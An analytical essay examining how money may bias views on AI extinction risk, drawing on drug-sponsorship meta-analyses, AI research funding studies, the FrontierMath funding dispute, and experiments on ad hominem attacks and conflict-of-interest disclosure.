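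Some lab employees have given their own estimates. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a similar figure. But reporters quote employees who are willing to speak, and many others may keep quiet because they think the chance is close to zero.

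### Why an employer says little about an incentive

Even with a good sample of lab staff, an employer's name would be a poor measure of what somebody stands to gain. None of these surveys compared people by the shares they owned. A professor who owns stock in a start-up, consults for Google or depends on a company for computing power still counts as an academic. An engineer on a fixed salary at an insurance firm counts as industry, though a ban on superintelligence would cost him nothing.

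The incentive could also push either way. An Anthropic researcher with shares gains from public fear of AI if it makes the company look powerful, and loses if it leads to a ban. If these incentives cause half of her colleagues to overstate the risk and half to understate it, their average answer could match that of people with no shares, even if many individual answers are heavily biased.

People also choose their jobs, so a safety charity's staff will give more worried answers than an advertising company's even if pay doesn't affect anyone's views. Researchers with strong fears about AI may join Anthropic, because its founders shared those fears, or refuse to work at any lab. Selection could therefore make lab staff look more or less worried than academics, depending on which choice is more common.

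Safety researchers have an incentive too, since most of their jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously. The safety researchers Field surveyed averaged 1.57, an answer that would protect their careers. But they would have given the same answer if they understood the evidence better than anyone else, or if they had chosen the work because they were worried. An accelerationist who trusts company researchers over safety researchers has to explain why a salary from OpenAI distorts judgement less than a grant from Coefficient Giving, and a doomer who trusts safety researchers more has to explain why the grant distorts it less.

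Following the same researchers over time could help separate these explanations. If they became less worried after joining a company, or more worried after taking a safety grant, that would be some evidence that the money had changed their minds, though they might also have learned something from the new work. AI Impacts has surveyed the field four times since 2016, but each time it contacts people who have published recently and reports their answers anonymously, so its results show changes in the average view but not in any individual's.

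Researchers' average view may well have changed again. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. O'Donovan and AI Impacts both surveyed researchers before the Hugging Face attack and before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and either event could have changed researchers' minds even if their pay stayed the same.

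## How funding shapes research, and how audiences react to charges of bias

Money can influence research without changing what any researcher believes. A company can decide which questions its scientists study, which comparisons they make and which results they publish, and surveys of researchers' opinions would miss all of this. The best measurements of this influence come from medicine, because most drug trials have a named sponsor and test much the same thing, whether a treatment works.

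### What drug companies get for their money

In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. For this review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives the main results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did.

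| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

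Only four papers in the review dealt with harms, and their confidence interval is so wide that sponsorship could have made favourable results either more or less common. TranspariMED (2017) said that company studies routinely show fewer harms, but the review did not establish this.

Sponsors can produce such a gap without falsifying data. Lundh's team looked for the usual flaws, such as careless assignment of patients to groups or failure to follow them up, and found them about equally often in both kinds of study. Industry's trials were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. TranspariMED says sponsors can also influence the outcome by how they frame the question and by reporting favourable results selectively. If a company withholds its disappointing trials, the ones it publishes can still pass a reviewer's checks. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review,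 told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

A sponsor can also choose a weak competitor. If a company tests a full dose of its own drug against a low dose of a rival's, it can truthfully report that its drug worked better. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials involving statins, which lower cholesterol. The conclusions favoured the drug being tested in 49 per cent of trials and the comparison drug in only 15 per cent. Ninety-five of the trials disclosed industry funding, but only 20 of those explained the sponsor's role.

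Interpretation seems especially easy to influence. A separate Cochrane review compared systematic reviews (surveys of all the studies on a question) with and without financial conflicts of interest. It found no evidence that their results differed, though only two studies had examined this. But the reviews with conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often.

Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work, and sometimes they are right. But that would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies match their own results less often than those of other studies do.

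### Professors with technology money

Research funders can also steer scientists away from a subject. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how American tobacco companies set up a council to fund independent research on smoking and health. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers, many of them good science. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking. Lawyers often made the funding decisions and rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The industry also paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

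Abdalla and Abdalla examined whether technology companies could do the same. They looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 per cent) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. The number with some financial tie to these companies rises to 32 if doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, are also counted.

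These figures are less damning than they look. The 97 per cent figure leaves out 16 professors who wrote about ethics but whose funding the team could not establish. When they are included, the share with a confirmed tie is 65 per cent. Among professors who worked on AI generally, 48 of the 83 with known funding had direct grants or awards. That is 58 per cent, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics, so companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists for this money. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits forced the companies to release their documents.

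Computing power has since given companies another kind of influence. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this influence in a 2023 paper, which Eastwood summarises for MIT in *Study*. Industry was hiring about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier, and it built 96 per cent of the largest models. Ahmed worried that if companies also set the benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, academics would work on whatever scores well on them.

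Newer studies have mostly measured researchers' ties to industry more precisely. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found at least one industry author on 28 per cent of papers about language processing, and on more than a third in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted papers as industry-funded only if they acknowledged company funding. Of nearly 50,000 papers at ten leading AI conferences, the share with such funding rose to 11 per cent in 2020 and fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. The funding itself may have attracted the extra citations, or companies may have chosen the best researchers and given them better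 computers.

### Which dangers the labs study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closer to testing whether money changes the research itself. They collected generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias was far more prominent at the universities.

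Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for mentions of problems that arise once people use a product. They found them in 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers, and concluded that corporate labs "severely neglect" these problems. The table gives their counts for five subjects, adjusted for shared authorship. Percentages are based on the adjusted totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

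| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

The companies wrote proportionately less about misinformation, which could embarrass them. But they wrote about errors at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because customers want accurate answers, and the universities gave hardly any more attention to persuasion and addiction than the companies did. The universities wrote more about medical uses, which could be partly because they have medical schools. It is reasonable to say that both groups neglected these topics.

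Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choices on both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk in which the model itself is the source of danger. If they are right about the philosophy, this is some evidence for the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, at least inside the labs. But their counts can't separate the two causes, because worry about lawsuits and worry about superintelligence would each lead a company to publish more on alignment than on the harm its chatbot does to teenagers.

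Research on social media, which some of the same companies fund, shows a similar pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. Half had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through employment, funding or collaboration, but only a fifth of the articles disclosed any such tie. Authors with ties wrote a larger than expected share of the articles on why users spread false news, and a smaller than expected share of those on how the platforms work. It suits a platform when researchers study its users' mistakes instead of its design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or supported people whose interests already suited them.

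These AI and social media studies show ties, citations and choices of topic, but none shows that company money altered a conclusion. A review like Lundh's would need many papers on the same question with different sponsors, and AI safety has few. Companies also control much of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings show. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that, unlike with most other global scientific problems, the data needed to study these technologies belong to the companies that regulators might restrain.

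The studies also don't count money from safety philanthropies as a conflict of interest. A foundation that funds research on extinction influences which topics researchers choose, much as a company that funds research on alignment does, and nobody has measured either funder's effect on their conclusions.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's economists

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of new and very hard mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the test and had apparently told Epoch not to reveal this until OpenAI unveiled o3. Most people had assumed that the test was independent of the companies whose models it measured.

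The arrangement came out after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to the post, as The Decoder reported, most of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems knew nothing about OpenAI's role, even after the announcement. The contractor thought the mathematicians should have known, before agreeing to the work, that it might help make AI more capable. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and soon to be a founder of Mechanize, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

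OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that Epoch was holding back some problems to check the results. The project's lead then clarified that Epoch had not yet finished this separate set. None of this shows that o3's score was wrong, but while OpenAI was using the score to advertise the model, outsiders had to rely on a promise they had not heard about.

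Epoch now publishes a list of its funders, which include a frontier lab and Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant in October 2026 was Epoch's largest recent one. Someone looking for bias could point to either one. The two donors disagree about much, but both have an interest in evidence that AI is advancing quickly. The safety funder can use it to show that the danger is near, and the lab can use it to sell its models.

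*Wired* reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI that September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Other people told the magazine that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a memo to staff that because the company was putting AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as raise problems.

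If Cunningham was right, OpenAI influenced research in the way that is hardest to detect, because each paper it did publish could be accurate. The account depends on people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't count unwritten papers. The account also fits badly with the theory that labs advertise through fear, since a company doing that would gladly have published alarming research about lost jobs.

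### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

Experiments show cause and effect better than publication counts do, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction charge with three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in Britain and the United States that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

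Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines in one style, so that differences in tone would not affect participants' answers. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

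The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. People thought these harms were more likely than extinction, regardless of which headlines they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. By a rough calculation from its published figures, the true effect there could lie anywhere between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect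 is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The experiments test the charge of distraction only on ordinary readers. People can give high ratings to every danger on a list, but a parliamentary committee that spends the morning on superintelligence has less time for policing software. Participants also saw five headlines once, rather than years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the findings leave open whether extinction narratives affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Bruce Schneier and others who complain about distraction are often talking about these effects on institutions.

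Critics who make the institutional version of the charge must also show that talk of extinction caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk increased investment in AI and so diverted attention from its harms. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made people more worried about extinction. It also argues that OpenAI's agreements with departing staff look like an attempt to restrict discussion of all harms, rather than to distract from some by talking about others.

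Some advocates have concluded that warning of extinction is a poor way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that AI worries the public more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of these researchers work for advocacy groups, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work. If campaigners take their advice, present harms will get more attention, but it will also be easier to accuse the movement of hiding what it fears most.

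### What an accusation does to a claim

People in both camps keep pointing out their opponents' financial interests, and an experiment suggests why. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American college students a questionnaire containing scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. Barnes and Johnston's team chose or invented obscure subjects so that the students wouldn't already have opinions about them. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers.

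Participants saw some claims alone and others with a one-sentence attack. They might read, for example, that the researcher had used no control group, faked data or been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for more than eight years. They then rated each claim on a six-point scale, after being told to judge whether it was true, not whether they liked the researcher. Barnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States. The table shows how far each attack lowered the average rating.

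| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues thought the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

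The first four attacks did similar damage, with no statistically significant differences between them. The last two had no clear effect. Listing an opponent's investments in public would therefore discredit him more than calling him incompetent.

A conflict of interest deserves some discount, but not as much as fraud. Lundh's figures can be used to show the difference, with a few invented numbers added. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials favour 80 per cent of those that do and 20 per cent of those that don't. After a favourable independent trial, the probability that a drug works is

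0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Independent trials are favourable half the time overall, so a risk ratio of 1.27 makes sponsored trials favourable 63.5 per cent of the time. In the worst case, all the extra successes come from drugs that don't work, whose success rate rises from 20 to 47 per cent. The probability after a favourable sponsored trial is then

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.47) = 63%

If the researcher faked the data, the trial is worthless and the probability returns to 50 per cent. Even in the worst case, then, the sponsor's funding justifies lowering the probability by 17 points, compared with 30 for fraud, yet the participants treated the two as roughly equal.

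Accusations of bias are useful to people with a weak case. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites claim that medicine is full of conflicts of interest. Medicine does have such conflicts, but vaccines still work.

One more accusation of bias would probably have less effect in the AI dispute than the accusation had in the experiment. The participants knew nothing about the foot powder and heard no reply from the researcher, whereas most people who follow AI already know that Dario Amodei runs an AI company and Marc Andreessen invests in several. It is also obvious that a consultant has a financial incentive to praise his client's product, but people disagree about whether an AI company gains or loses by warning about its own.

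### When speakers admit their interests

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by asking volunteers to estimate the value of jars of coins, with advice from other volunteers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate and others when they were high, and some estimators learned about this incentive.

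Advisers exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed, and listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jar holds $15 and a biased adviser says $19 when his incentive is undisclosed. If disclosure leads him to say $23 and the listener takes off only $2, she estimates $21, which is further from the truth than the $19 she would have believed without disclosure.

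Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons, which they examined further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An adviser may exaggerate because he expects the listener to discount what he says. He may also feel morally free to push harder once he has warned her.

People in Barnes's experiment reacted strongly to a conflict of interest, while people in Cain's reacted too little. One likely reason is that Barnes's participants learned of the conflict through something presented as an attack. Cain's estimators also needed the advice, because they had no better way to judge the jars. Most of the public is in a similar position with superintelligence, so telling people who pays an expert may not protect them much.

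Later experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that some found benefits when advisers faced feedback, penalties or professional norms. Cain and Banker think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors with conflicts of interest usually believe their own advice, and many people on both sides of the AI dispute probably do too.

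Other differences may make disclosure less harmful in the AI debate than in the laboratory. A student who misleads a stranger about a jar loses nothing afterwards, but AI executives, evaluators and campaigners make public statements for years, and rivals search their old ones for mistakes. Disclosure also made the research on drug companies possible, because Lundh's team had to know who had paid for each trial.

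No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to AI companies' warnings. Researchers could show participants the same statement about extinction and randomly attribute it to a professor, an AI company's chief executive or an employee who had just resigned. Some participants would also learn that the company was about to sell shares. The researchers could then ask how dangerous participants thought AI was, whether they wanted stricter laws and whether they would buy the company's product. The last question would directly test the theory that the warnings work as advertising.
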